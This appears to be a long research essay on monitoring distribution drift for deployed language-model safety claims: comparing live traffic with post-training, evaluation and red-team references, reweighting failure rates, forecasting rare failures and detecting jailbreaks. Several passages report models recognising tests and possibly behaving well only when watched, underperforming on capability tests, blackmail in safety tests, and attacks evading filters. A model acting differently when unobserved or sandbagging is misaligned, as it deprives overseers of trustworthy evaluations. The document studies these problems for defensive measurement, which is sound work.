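The method also has a statistical basis. If the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs were known, their likelihood ratio would be the best possible test for telling them apart. Nobody knows what the unfamiliar inputs will be, so Zhang and colleagues replace their distribution with the base model, which represents human language in general. The base model can fill this role because its pretraining data is broad, although the same breadth makes that data a poor reference for measuring drift.

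They graded the score by the chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar text above a random familiar one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. After they fine-tuned Llama 2 on newsgroup posts, the ratio separated those posts from film reviews almost perfectly, with a grade of 1.000. Plain likelihood had a grade of 0.008, because the reviews were much shorter. On CLINC150, where the unfamiliar requests come from the same domain as the familiar ones, the ratio had a grade of 0.917.

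The ratio did worse than plain likelihood on two of three spam datasets when the researchers fine-tuned only on legitimate messages. On text messages, for example, the ratio scored 0.866 and plain likelihood 0.960. Spammers often misspell words on purpose to get past filters, so their messages are unlike the ordinary language the base model represents. Attacks on chat models that use odd spellings or strings of symbols might cause the same problem.

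Short questions were difficult too. With a model fine-tuned for mathematics, scoring only the question gave 0.21 when the unfamiliar questions came from a reading-comprehension test, much worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the model write an answer and computed the ratio for the answer instead. This gave 0.64 using the probability of the answer alone and 0.74 using the probability of the answer given the question. For a legal model, however, the answer alone gave 0.91 and the answer given the question gave 0.39, so a scoring method that works for one model may fail for another.

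These tests mostly measured whether text from another subject or dataset could be recognised, which can be easy. None measured whether a model would refuse a harmful request. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, found that LLaMA models could recognise text from a different domain almost perfectly without fine-tuning. New kinds of request within a familiar domain were much harder to recognise. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar requests, the smallest model accepted 59% of the unfamiliar banking requests and 74% of the unfamiliar travel requests. The largest accepted 20% and 8%, and fine-tuning also helped. Detecting a new way to ask for something dangerous may be closer to this harder problem, because the subject can stay the same.

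The ratio is also harder to interpret for a commercial chat model. Developers often fine-tune only on the responses, so the model doesn't directly learn how common each kind of prompt was. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that earn a reward, whether or not they resemble stored data. Scoring only the model's answers creates another problem if the model uses a stock refusal. Fine-tuning has made that refusal much more likely, so its ratio would be low, and every prompt that received it would look familiar, however new the prompt was.

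### Which data, and who can see it

Kutasov and colleagues describe three kinds of post-training data in Anthropic's safety training: documents, example conversations, and reinforcement learning environments. The documents include discussions of the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, training on such documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. A reference distribution made only of user prompts would leave out these documents, even though they affected safety.

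The developer must also decide how much weight to give each kind of data. The proportions in a training set reflect what the developer wanted to teach rather than what users send, so a failure rate averaged over the training prompts would be a poor estimate of the rate in deployment.

Looking for live inputs that have no close match in the safety data is more useful than computing a single distance between that data and all live traffic. The developer can record which behavior training rewarded for each safety prompt, then grade the model's answers to the unmatched inputs first. It should also grade some answers to matched inputs, because the model may wrongly refuse a harmless question, such as one about a database, that closely resembles a safety prompt.

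Outsiders usually can't compare inputs with a model's post-training data, because developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI describe parts of their post-training in papers but do not publish the full data. A public instruction dataset is a poor substitute, because distance from it measures only how unusual an input is compared with prompts that another developer chose. The data can also change from one model to the next. Anthropic trained only two production models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on the scenarios that closely resembled its blackmail tests, so even a leaked copy of one model's data could be the wrong reference for another.

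An auditor without the training data can still compute the likelihood ratio if both the base model and its fine-tuned version are available. Zhang and colleagues point out that many such pairs can be downloaded. The auditor cannot compute the ratio for a commercial model whose developer keeps the weights private.

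## What does comparison with safety evaluation sets show?

Testers measure a failure rate on a safety evaluation set, so comparing that set with live traffic is directly relevant to whether the rate still applies. A comparison with early traffic or post-training data would need a further argument to show that it is relevant to that rate.

The evaluation set is nevertheless a poor baseline for a drift alarm, because testers deliberately fill it with dangerous requests. In the four-reference example, attacks make up 0.1% of early traffic and 60% of the evaluation set. Testers need many attacks to observe failures, because the model fails on about one attack in 50, and a set of 1,000 prompts that matched early traffic would contain only one attack. But the high share of attacks would set off an ordinary drift alarm from the first day. It also makes the raw failure rate useless as a forecast,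 since the model fails on about 1,210 of every 100,000 evaluation prompts, compared with 14.5 of every 100,000 inputs in early traffic.

### How far real test sets are from real use

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chats. On a neural embedding, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.19 to each other and 0.055 to the real queries. Real queries are so varied that two of them would probably have a low similarity too. The result is therefore better evidence that the benchmarks are narrow than that they are far from real use. On two other measures, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so a drift score could depend on which benchmark a developer used. The real queries were mostly ordinary use, and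 Kaur draws no conclusion about how close the benchmarks are to real attacks.

OpenAI has published failure rates for the same models on test prompts and in real use. Its "Challenging Prompts" come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues list the results for GPT-5.4, including these:

| Category | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Failures per 100,000 answers in use |
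|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |

No single factor would convert failure rates on the test prompts into failure rates in use. The failure rate for violence was about 1,200 times as high on the test prompts as in use, while the rate for sexual content was about 60 times as high. Non-violent wrongdoing had no failures on the test prompts, but its failure rate in use was about three times that for self-harm.

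The test prompts also did not reliably predict whether a new model would be better or worse than the last. Of the 13 cases in which the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the prompts predicted the right direction in 7, while replaying ordinary conversations did so in 12. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for example, violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 in use but rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the test prompts. Three of the six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on any test prompt, so the prompts could not show a change.

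People who build such tests know about the gap. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality* and found no clear view of how to deal with threats to external validity, which are reasons a test result might not hold outside the test.

### Models can tell tests from real use

A language model can be used to distinguish a reference from live traffic. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 generate transcripts in real use, replayed conversations, and six groups of tests. They gave each transcript, with no other context, to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether the transcript came from real use or an evaluation.

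| Source of transcripts | Number | Classified as evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 300,000 | 5.38% |
| Replayed conversations | 224,000 | 5.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 10,000 | 99.99% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 1,000 | 100% |
| Four sets of coding, maths and research tasks | about 5,000 | 98.9–100% |

The detector's written reasoning suggests that it relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. When it misclassified real traffic, the users were mostly testing the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

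These rates put a floor under the distance. Total variation distance is at least as large as the difference between how often any fixed rule flags one distribution and how often it flags the other. For the test set with the lowest rate, that difference is 98.9 − 5.4, or about 93 points out of a possible 100. A monitor that used these tests as its reference would be close to saturation from the start. (The transcripts include the model's answers, so the floor applies to whole transcripts and not strictly to inputs.)

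The nearly equal rates for real and replayed conversations are weaker evidence that the two match. The detector checked for signs of a test, and two sets of transcripts can have equally few such signs but differ in other ways.

None of the six groups was a plain set of harmful chat requests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) covered more kinds of test, with 413 evaluation transcripts and 333 transcripts from public records of real use. Li and colleagues asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to measure the model. The score was the chance that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each commercial family the newest model scored highest. Li and colleagues built on an earlier benchmark by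 Needham and colleagues (2025), on which the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic tasks.

OpenAI's detector would score about 0.97 on the same scale. The transcripts used probably explain much of the difference. Over 40% of the real transcripts in *EvalDetectBench* came from agents, mostly in coding sessions, and a real coding session looks more like a coding test than a chat does. Developers should therefore measure how easily their own tests can be distinguished from their own traffic.

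The answer also depends on how the question is worded. On one set of coding tests, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "evaluation" when asked about the task's motivation, but did so more than 89% of the time when asked about its origin.

Li and colleagues also found that ratings of how closely a conversation resembles real use depend partly on which model wrote the assistant's side. All the models they tested rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model wrote the assistant's side accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, and regenerating up to nine of the last messages with another model barely reduced this effect. A replay keeps the old model's earlier answers, so it could carry over the same bias. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-5.2 had written both the old and new answers, so the bias would not have arisen.

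### Why matching requests may get different answers

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, it can answer a live request differently from a test prompt even when the two match on everything a monitor records. OpenAI wrote in a 2026 post that awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment tests. It also warned that if a model's good behaviour depends on believing it is being monitored, that behaviour may disappear in deployment when the model doesn't believe this.

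Safety tests can make a model's behavior look better or worse than it would be in deployment. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it infers that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In a test of dangerous abilities, it may deliberately underperform. Adding a standard margin to a test result therefore can't correct it.

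Williams and colleagues found evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2's written reasoning in 26.8% of samples from tests for scheming and 0.018% of samples from real use. Graders also judged more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations that this awareness had affected the model's decision.

Reading a model's reasoning may miss many cases where it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models (2026)* reports that a simple classifier could separate WildChat prompts from evaluation prompts using models' internal activations, although more than 93.9% of samples contained no stated awareness of a test. However, the two kinds of prompt differ in topic and style, so the activations might reflect those differences rather than recognition of a test.

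The cue is part of the input, but the monitor's description of the input usually omits it. For example, a test might ask for a dangerous recipe in one sentence, while a user asks for it after twenty messages about cooking. A monitor that only counts topics would treat the two requests as the same. A developer can check how much this matters by putting the same requests in both settings and comparing the failure rates. If the rates differ, a low drift score by topic is weak evidence for the safety claim.

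### Finding live inputs that nobody tested

An evaluation set is more useful for checking coverage. In the four-reference example, the evaluation set contained all four kinds of input despite its distance from early traffic.

Live inputs aren't labelled by type, so a coverage check usually compares embeddings. For each live input, an engineer finds the nearest test prompt. If that prompt is farther away than a chosen radius, the engineer treats the input as uncovered and adds it to a list for grading.

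The share of live inputs that count as untested depends on the chosen radius. Suppose that 40% of live inputs have no test prompt within a distance of 0.2, 8% have none within 0.4, and 0.3% have none within 0.6. The company could truthfully report any of these figures. With a radius near zero, almost every live input would count as untested, and with a large enough radius none would. Publishing the whole curve of untested share against radius is more informative than publishing a single percentage.

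One way to choose a radius is to measure the distance from each test prompt to its nearest neighbour in the set and take the 95th percentile. This radius shrinks as the prompts become more alike, so most traffic looks untested against a set of near-identical prompts, while the same traffic looks covered by a sparse, scattered set.

The radius should reflect how the model behaves. Suppose the model's chance of failing can change by at most L for each unit of distance. A live input within r of a test prompt then has a failure rate at most L × r above that of the prompt. If the test prompts support a rate of 14.5 per 100,000 and the ceiling is 30 per 100,000, L × r can be at most 15.5 per 100,000. Nobody knows L for a language model, and it may be very large, since small changes in wording can turn a refusal into an answer. A developer can at least compare pairs of test prompts to find the distance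 beyond which the result on one no longer predicts the result on the other. This distance will probably differ by subject, because a small change in wording is likely to matter more in a question about nerve agents than in one about pasta.

Even with a good radius, the uncovered inputs can still cause harm. If 0.3% of traffic has no tested neighbour, that traffic could add as many as 300 failures per 100,000 inputs, ten times the ceiling.

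For agents, comparing only the user's request with safety benchmarks would overstate how well the benchmarks cover deployment. A benchmark might contain a request similar to the one that opens a six-hour coding session, but nothing similar to the session's two-hundredth step. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents (2026)* examined 40 benchmarks and found that only 5 ran in containers or live systems, and that none systematically measured how safety degrades over a long interaction.

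Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, give some evidence of how badly results can carry over to untested kinds of request. Using 393 harmful requests from the HELM Safety benchmark, they picked the model from a pool that gave the fewest harmful answers on one part of the data. On the rest, they measured how much more often it gave harmful answers than the best model chosen with hindsight. Their main experiment holds out categories within a single collection of prompts, so it does not show whether results carry over from one collection to another.

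The model they picked did worse by 0.3 to 3 percentage points, depending on pool size, when they split the requests at random, and by 4.5 to 11.3 points when they held out whole categories. The model that looked safest on the tested categories was therefore a less reliable choice for the others.

However, only three of seven collections met the test that Bhatti and Vaddina had registered. For pools of two models on HELM Safety, removing the copyright category cut the difference between the two kinds of split from 4.1 points to 1.1. The 11.3-point figure came from combining two automated judges, and it fell to 1.2 when they used only one. Results can fail to carry over to an untested category, but these experiments don't support a general estimate of how much worse the results get.

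### Reweighting the results to match traffic

If the evaluation set contains every kind of live input, a developer can correct for the wrong proportions in the same way as for an unrepresentative beta test, by weighting each prompt by its kind's share of live traffic over its share of the test set:

w = Q(kind) / P(kind).

The estimated failure rate in deployment is the average of w × y over all prompts, where y is 1 if the model failed and 0 otherwise.

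Here is the calculation for 1,000 evaluation prompts in the four-reference example, reweighted to early traffic:

| Kind of input | Test prompts | Weight | Expected failures in the test | Effect of one failure on the estimate, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 100 | 80 / 10 = 8 | 0.005 | 800 |
| Coding agents | 100 | 15 / 10 = 1.5 | 0.05 | 150 |
| Medical questions | 200 | 4.9 / 20 = 0.245 | 0.04 | 24.5 |
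| Attacks | 600 | 0.1 / 60 = 0.0017 | 12 | 0.17 |

Multiplying the last two columns row by row and adding the products gives about 14.5 per 100,000, so the method is right on average, but a single test will rarely come close to that figure. In about nine tests out of ten, every failure will be on an attack, and the estimate will be around 2 per 100,000. In about one in twenty, the model will fail on a coding prompt, and the estimate will be 150 or more.

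The cause is that a few prompts carry most of the weight. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many equally weighted observations would be as informative:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw².

The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 6,637, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 6,637, or about 151. The 600 attack prompts contribute almost nothing to it. The formula leaves out differences in failure rate between kinds, and with the rates in this example, the precision is closer to that of 330 ordinary conversations. That is still far too few to check a ceiling of 30 per 100,000.

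If the model fails on none of the 100 ordinary chat prompts, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate for chat is about 3%. Chat makes up 80% of traffic, so it could still contribute about 2,400 failures per 100,000.

Similar prompts reduce the information further. Many test sets contain families of prompts made from the same template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Kaur describes the usual correction, which divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the family size and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. For families of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, which would reduce the effective sample from 151 to about 79.

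The developer could choose a better mix in advance. The most efficient set for estimating the overall failure rate in this example would have about 57% chat, 34% coding agents, 7% medical questions and just over 1% attacks. That set would be nearly useless for judging resistance to attack, so a developer that makes claims about both needs two sets.

Reweighting also assumes that the failure rate within each kind of request is the same in the test as in use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple version that depends heavily on this assumption. For each category of harmful request, it multiplies the share the model doesn't refuse by how common the category is in WildChat. The paper's example uses Claude 3 Haiku's results on the safety benchmark AIR 2024. The last column below shows the results of applying the formula to the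 figures listed in the paper.

| Category | Not refused | Share of WildChat | Product per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 901 |

Yu and colleagues report about 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content, which would fit if the shares of those two categories were swapped. Either way, weighting greatly increases the differences between categories, from a factor of about 9 in the share of requests not refused to a factor of several hundred in the weighted values.

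However, the products are not failure rates in deployment, because people who build benchmarks choose requests that a model ought to refuse, while a WildChat conversation filed under violence might be a request for a battle scene. This difference could be misleading. In OpenAI's figures for Challenging Prompts, the gap between tests and real use was about 20 times as large for violence as for sexual content. A developer would have to match difficulty as well as subject, which requires grading some real conversations from each category.

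### Forecasting from test prompts to a much larger number of queries

A small test could miss a failure that appears only after many thousands of queries, even if test prompts and live inputs came from the same distribution. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from queries on which the model has not yet visibly failed.

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a query that usually gets a refusal may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this chance the elicitation probability. They measure it for every test query, look at the ten highest values, and extrapolate to the highest value they would expect among many more queries. They transform each probability p into a score

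ψ = −log(−log p),

and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the number of queries.

If p is written as a power of ten, the line means that each tenfold increase in queries divides the exponent by the same number. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so each tenfold increase divides it by 1.5. The forecast is then about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, for the worst query in 10,000 and about 10^−1.8, or 1.7%, for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries might therefore give warning of a serious problem even if it produces no harmful answers.

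Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used small subsets to forecast the worst query in much larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value. Over a wider range of sizes, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes less computation than judging whole answers but may miss harmful answers that are worded differently.

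The method assumes that evaluation queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because the same model wrote both sets of queries from the same instruction. Jones and colleagues say they did not study shifts between the two, and that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model. They hope past queries will often represent future ones, and suggest building test sets from earlier use or a small beta test.

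Drift can therefore undermine such a forecast even when it is far too small to measure, because the forecast depends on the few most dangerous queries. A new way of asking that made up 1 in 10,000 live queries could include the most dangerous one while changing the total variation distance by only 0.0001. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure live queries after release, which would update the forecast as people's requests change and make it less dependent on the original test set.

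## What does comparison with red-team prompts show?

Comparing live traffic with red-team prompts shows how much of it resembles known attacks. It doesn't show whether the system would withstand a new attack, which is what claims of resistance are usually about. The comparison also reverses the usual meaning of a drift score, because ordinary traffic should be far from the red-team prompts and movement toward them is the warning sign.

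### What decides the mix

Red-team prompts come from a search for failures, so the share of each kind of prompt depends on how people searched. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who create or reuse red-team datasets. Twenty of them treated the work as exploring a vast space of possible prompts to find the ones that succeed, and they wanted to cover that space without collecting near-copies. A dataset built this way would match the proportions of attacks that real attackers send only by luck. Nineteen of the 22 worked on single messages, so their data would contain few attacks spread over a long conversation.

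Deadlines and rewards also affect what people try. In the red-teaming challenge described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), one family of attacks appeared in 51% of the dialogues, although another had the highest success rate. Participants had limited time and resources, and wrote their attacks without optimisation software. In the 3,000 hours of red teaming reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), participants mostly exploited the way the organisers graded answers instead of getting past the safeguards being tested. A set built from those attempts would partly reflect the grading scheme.

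Even the same community can produce quite different red-team prompt sets. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) compared six public collections totalling 2.2 million conversations. Two came from red-team events at successive editions of DEF CON, a hacker conference, and the largest differences in the study were between those two. A conversation from one edition was longer than one from the other about 72% of the time, ignoring ties. A company that replaced one year's set with the next year's could therefore see its drift score change even if its traffic stayed the same.

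The searchers' choices also determine the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. If 20 of a team's 100 prompts succeed, the rate is 20%. If the team then tries 100 more prompts of a kind that never works, the rate falls to 10%, though the model is the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on attack success rates that aren't comparable.

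### Counting matches instead of measuring distance

In the four-reference example, a tenfold rise in attacks lowered live traffic's distance from the red-team set from 90 to only 89.1 points, a drop too small to notice on a chart.

An engineer could count the live inputs that resemble known attacks, either by flagging every input whose embedding is close to that of a known attack or by training a classifier on the attacks. If the matching were perfect, the count would rise from about 100 to about 1,000 per 100,000 inputs.

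Matching is never perfect, and harmless inputs outnumber attacks so heavily that wrongly matching even a small share of them can hide most of the rise in attacks. This table assumes that the matcher catches 90% of attacks.

| Harmless inputs wrongly matched | Matches per 100,000 before | Matches per 100,000 after | Apparent rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 900 | 10 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 910 | 9.1 times |
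| 1 in 1,000 | 190 | 999 | 5.3 times |
| 1 in 100 | 1,089 | 1,890 | 1.7 times |

The company could subtract the expected false matches, but it would have to know their rate very precisely. If the rate rose from 1% to 1.1% while actual attacks stayed at 0.1%, the corrected attack rate would double.

False matches can increase just because more people are talking about attacks. Google ran into this problem when it searched a public archive of web pages for prompt injections, which are instructions placed in a document to hijack an AI system that reads it. The search produced an overwhelming number of false positives, and most of the injections it found were educational material, such as research papers and security articles. The same would happen with a chat assistant if thousands of curious people pasted in a well-publicised attack and asked how it worked.

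The red-team set itself can cause false matches. Creo and colleagues inspected samples from the two DEF CON sets and a third collection, and found that in most of the conversations people were asking general-knowledge questions or trying out the system, not attacking it. Matching traffic against the unfiltered records would therefore flag plenty of ordinary chat.

### When matches become rarer

A fall in matches can mean that there are fewer attacks, or that attackers have moved to methods the set doesn't contain. Suppose attacks make up 1% of traffic and a matcher with no false matches flags 900 inputs per 100,000. A month later it flags 450. If attacks have halved, the assistant's overall failure rate has dropped from about 32 to about 22 per 100,000, and the claim of at most 30 is true again. But the matcher would also flag 450 if attacks were as common as before and half were of a new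 kind it doesn't match. If the model fails on 10% of those instead of 2%, the overall rate is about 72 per 100,000.

Attackers have a reason to make the second explanation true. They drop methods that stop working, so a developer who trains the model to refuse everything in the red-team set encourages them to look for other methods.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how quickly a matcher goes out of date. They trained a detector on one month of known jailbreaks and ordinary requests, then tested it on the following nine months of 2023. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. At that pace, unfamiliar attacks would have reduced the number of matches by only about 5%, so if matches had halved, the drop would have been mostly due to fewer attacks.

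Their data probably understate the problem, however. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks were simulated draws from 76 prompts on a public website, weighted by users' votes. Real users of a public chatbot may copy popular prompts, but a determined attacker wouldn't. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it.

Retraining the detector every week on its own labels kept the miss rate at 0.3%, compared with about 4% for the original detector at the same false-alarm rate. Piet and colleagues expect this to fail when an entirely new kind of attack appears, because the detector would label it harmless and then train on that wrong label. They therefore built a second monitor that starts from harmful answers and tests whether the prompts that produced them also work for other harmful requests. It missed 4.1% of attacks but found some that the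 first detector had missed. A company could also grade a random sample of unmatched inputs, though the sample would need to be large to include a rare attack.

### Red-team attacks and attacks in real use

Researchers can rarely compare a red-team set directly with the attacks a company receives. Piet and colleagues write that testing on providers' own traffic would be most accurate but that privacy restrictions prevent it. The available comparisons use public conversations and web pages instead.

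Creo and colleagues found that real jailbreak attempts were about as complex as ordinary conversation. They used 12 measures, including vocabulary, readability and how predictable the text was to a language model. Only three of the 36 comparisons between types of conversation showed even a small difference. The largest was in length, where a message from a successful jailbreak was longer than one from a normal conversation about 60% of the time. A monitor that flagged unusually elaborate prompts would therefore miss most of these attempts.

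The weak point in Creo and colleagues' comparison is how they identified jailbreaks. They counted any conversation in which software rated the user's messages as toxic, which would include people who were merely swearing. Piet and colleagues checked by hand 1,200 WildChat prompts that had drawn a toxic answer from a small model, and found only 54 jailbreaks. The two teams applied different tests, but many of Creo and colleagues' "jailbreaks" probably weren't attacks, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

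The complexity of users' messages in WildChat also stayed about the same over time, while Piet and colleagues' detector got worse during much of the same period. The attacks in circulation can therefore change while their general complexity doesn't, and someone who monitored complexity would have seen no drift.

Benchmark attacks may be worded differently from real ones. *Intent Laundering* (2026) counted the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench and found far more openly alarming language than would be natural. It argues that even unskilled criminals rarely incriminate themselves so plainly. That claim is plausible, but the word counts cover only the benchmarks and can't show how criminals write.

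In Google's more recent web scan, researchers found no particularly sophisticated attacks and concluded that attackers were not yet using published research at scale, according to SecurityWeek. Malicious attempts still rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. A red-team set made up mostly of attacks from research papers would have been a poor match for what was on the web that winter. However, the scan covered text planted in web pages, and attacks that people type into a chat window may be different.

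Attack collections also differ from each other, so it is harder to build a matcher that works on collections it wasn't trained on. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) combines 105,000 samples from 18 datasets and tests classifiers on datasets left out of training. After two similar datasets were merged, six datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text. A classifier trained on such a mixture can do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from, without learning what an attack looks like. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes research in which the usual way of splitting data overstated detectors' performance by several points compared with testing on datasets left out of training. In the same research, several detectors in commercial use failed on attacks hidden in documents.

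### Can selected failures predict a new model's behaviour?

The best test of adversarially selected prompts as forecasts uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which should be strong candidates because real users wrote them. Williams and colleagues found that these prompts predicted the direction of the larger changes in failure rates in only 7 of 13 cases, while replayed traffic did so in 12.

Excluding the three extremism cases, in which the prompts could not show a change, the score is 7 of 10 against 9 of 10. For the 14 smaller changes, the Challenging Prompts were right 9 times and replay 8 times, so neither was much better than chance.

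Williams and colleagues also used the Challenging Prompts to forecast GPT-5.4's actual failure rates. For each category, they fitted a line to data from the three previous models, relating the logarithm of the failure rate on the prompts to the logarithm of the rate in use. They then used that line to estimate GPT-5.4's rate in use from its result on the prompts. Replay gave the better estimate in 6 of 9 categories. The table shows the three categories where the Challenging Prompts did better, followed by the three that account for nearly all of replay's overall advantage. The figures are failures per 100,000 answers.

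| Category | Observed in use | Replay forecast | Challenging Prompts forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

GPT-5.4 failed on none of the Challenging Prompts for non-violent wrongdoing or extremism, but the forecasts of its failure rates in both categories were far too low. Its results on these old failures poorly predicted how often it would fail on everything else.

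The statistical test of these estimates gave a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but it isn't confirmatory because the estimates include a correction for a mistake found after the results were seen. Williams and colleagues had miscalculated the Challenging Prompts forecasts, and fixing the mistake improved them. With the forecasts as registered, replay did better in 8 of 9 categories, with a p-value of 0.006.

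A p-value has its usual meaning only if the researchers settle the analysis before they know the outcome. Otherwise they could keep looking for mistakes until they got a result they liked. There is little reason to suspect that here, because the correction hurt their own method. But the result is fragile. The test compares it with all 512 ways of assigning a winner to each of the nine differences, and 24 of those favoured replay at least as strongly as the real result did. If 26 had, the p-value would have been above 0.05.

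### When a skewed sample can give a rate

A sample that deliberately overrepresents dangerous inputs can still give an accurate failure rate for deployment, but only if the developer knows how likely each input was to be sampled, and if every kind of input that might make the model fail had some chance of being sampled.

Suppose a company has a million logged conversations and software marks 10,000 of them as suspicious. The company grades all 10,000, plus a random 10,000 of the 990,000 unmarked conversations, so each graded conversation in the second group represents 99. If it finds 40 failures in the suspicious group and 1 in the other, the estimated total is 40 + 99 = 139, or about 14 per 100,000. If it had graded only the suspicious group, it would have counted 40 failures and could not have estimated how many it missed. If it had graded both groups and found no failures in the unmarked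 sample, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate among unmarked conversations would still be about 30 per 100,000.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to a model's answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. To estimate how often a model answers a particular request harmfully, they alter its internal activations so that harmful answers become more common. They then collect answers from the altered model and weight each by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the altered model would. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method works because they can calculate both probabilities exactly and make sure the altered model can produce any answer the original could.

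Red-team sets rarely meet either condition. Nobody can calculate the chance that a particular red-teamer would think of a particular prompt, or the chance that a user would send it. Whole categories are often missing too. In the four-reference example, ordinary chat causes about 4 of the 14.5 failures per 100,000 in early traffic, but the red-team set contains no ordinary chat. The weighting used for evaluation sets can't recover those failures, because there are no prompts in that category to weight. The Challenging Prompts have a similar gap even though they come from real traffic. A conversation enters the set because an earlier model failed on it, so the set excludes requests that only the new model gets wrong.

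### Failures that ordinary samples miss

Red-team prompts are useful because they reach severe failures that a sample of ordinary traffic would almost never contain. If attacks make up 0.1% of traffic, a developer would need a million random inputs to get 1,000 attacks, and most of those would be crude. A red team can write 1,000 good ones in a few weeks. A single successful attack disproves a claim that the system resists such attacks, however rare the prompt is. Williams and colleagues, whose replay method gave better forecasts, still regard tests with selected prompts as crucial for finding rare and severe failures.

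A failed search can also be informative if people searched hard, and it can provide evidence that no amount of ordinary traffic could. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an exercise in which participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. By the stricter standard, no participant got answers to more than six, even across all their attempts.

Whether a red team finds a harmful answer depends partly on how many times it tries each prompt. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, choosing the most likely word at every step. With words sampled at random and 10,000 attempts per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. When another language model paraphrased one request without trying to make it more effective, the estimated chance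 of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B also rose, from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A live input that closely matches a prompt the model refused in testing may therefore still produce a harmful answer, so a monitor should count matches to failed attacks as well as successful ones.

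## When should a reference be kept, and when replaced?

People's use of a system changes over time, so a company has to decide whether to keep the sample from its safety assessment as the reference or replace it with newer traffic. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) surveys drift detectors that work without labels and describes several types of reference. A fixed reference stays the same until somebody resets it. A growing reference keeps its start date and adds new data. A rolling reference keeps its length and moves forward in time. Most of the surveyed detectors use rolling windows, so an engineer who installs a ready-made detector may get a rolling reference without having chosen it.

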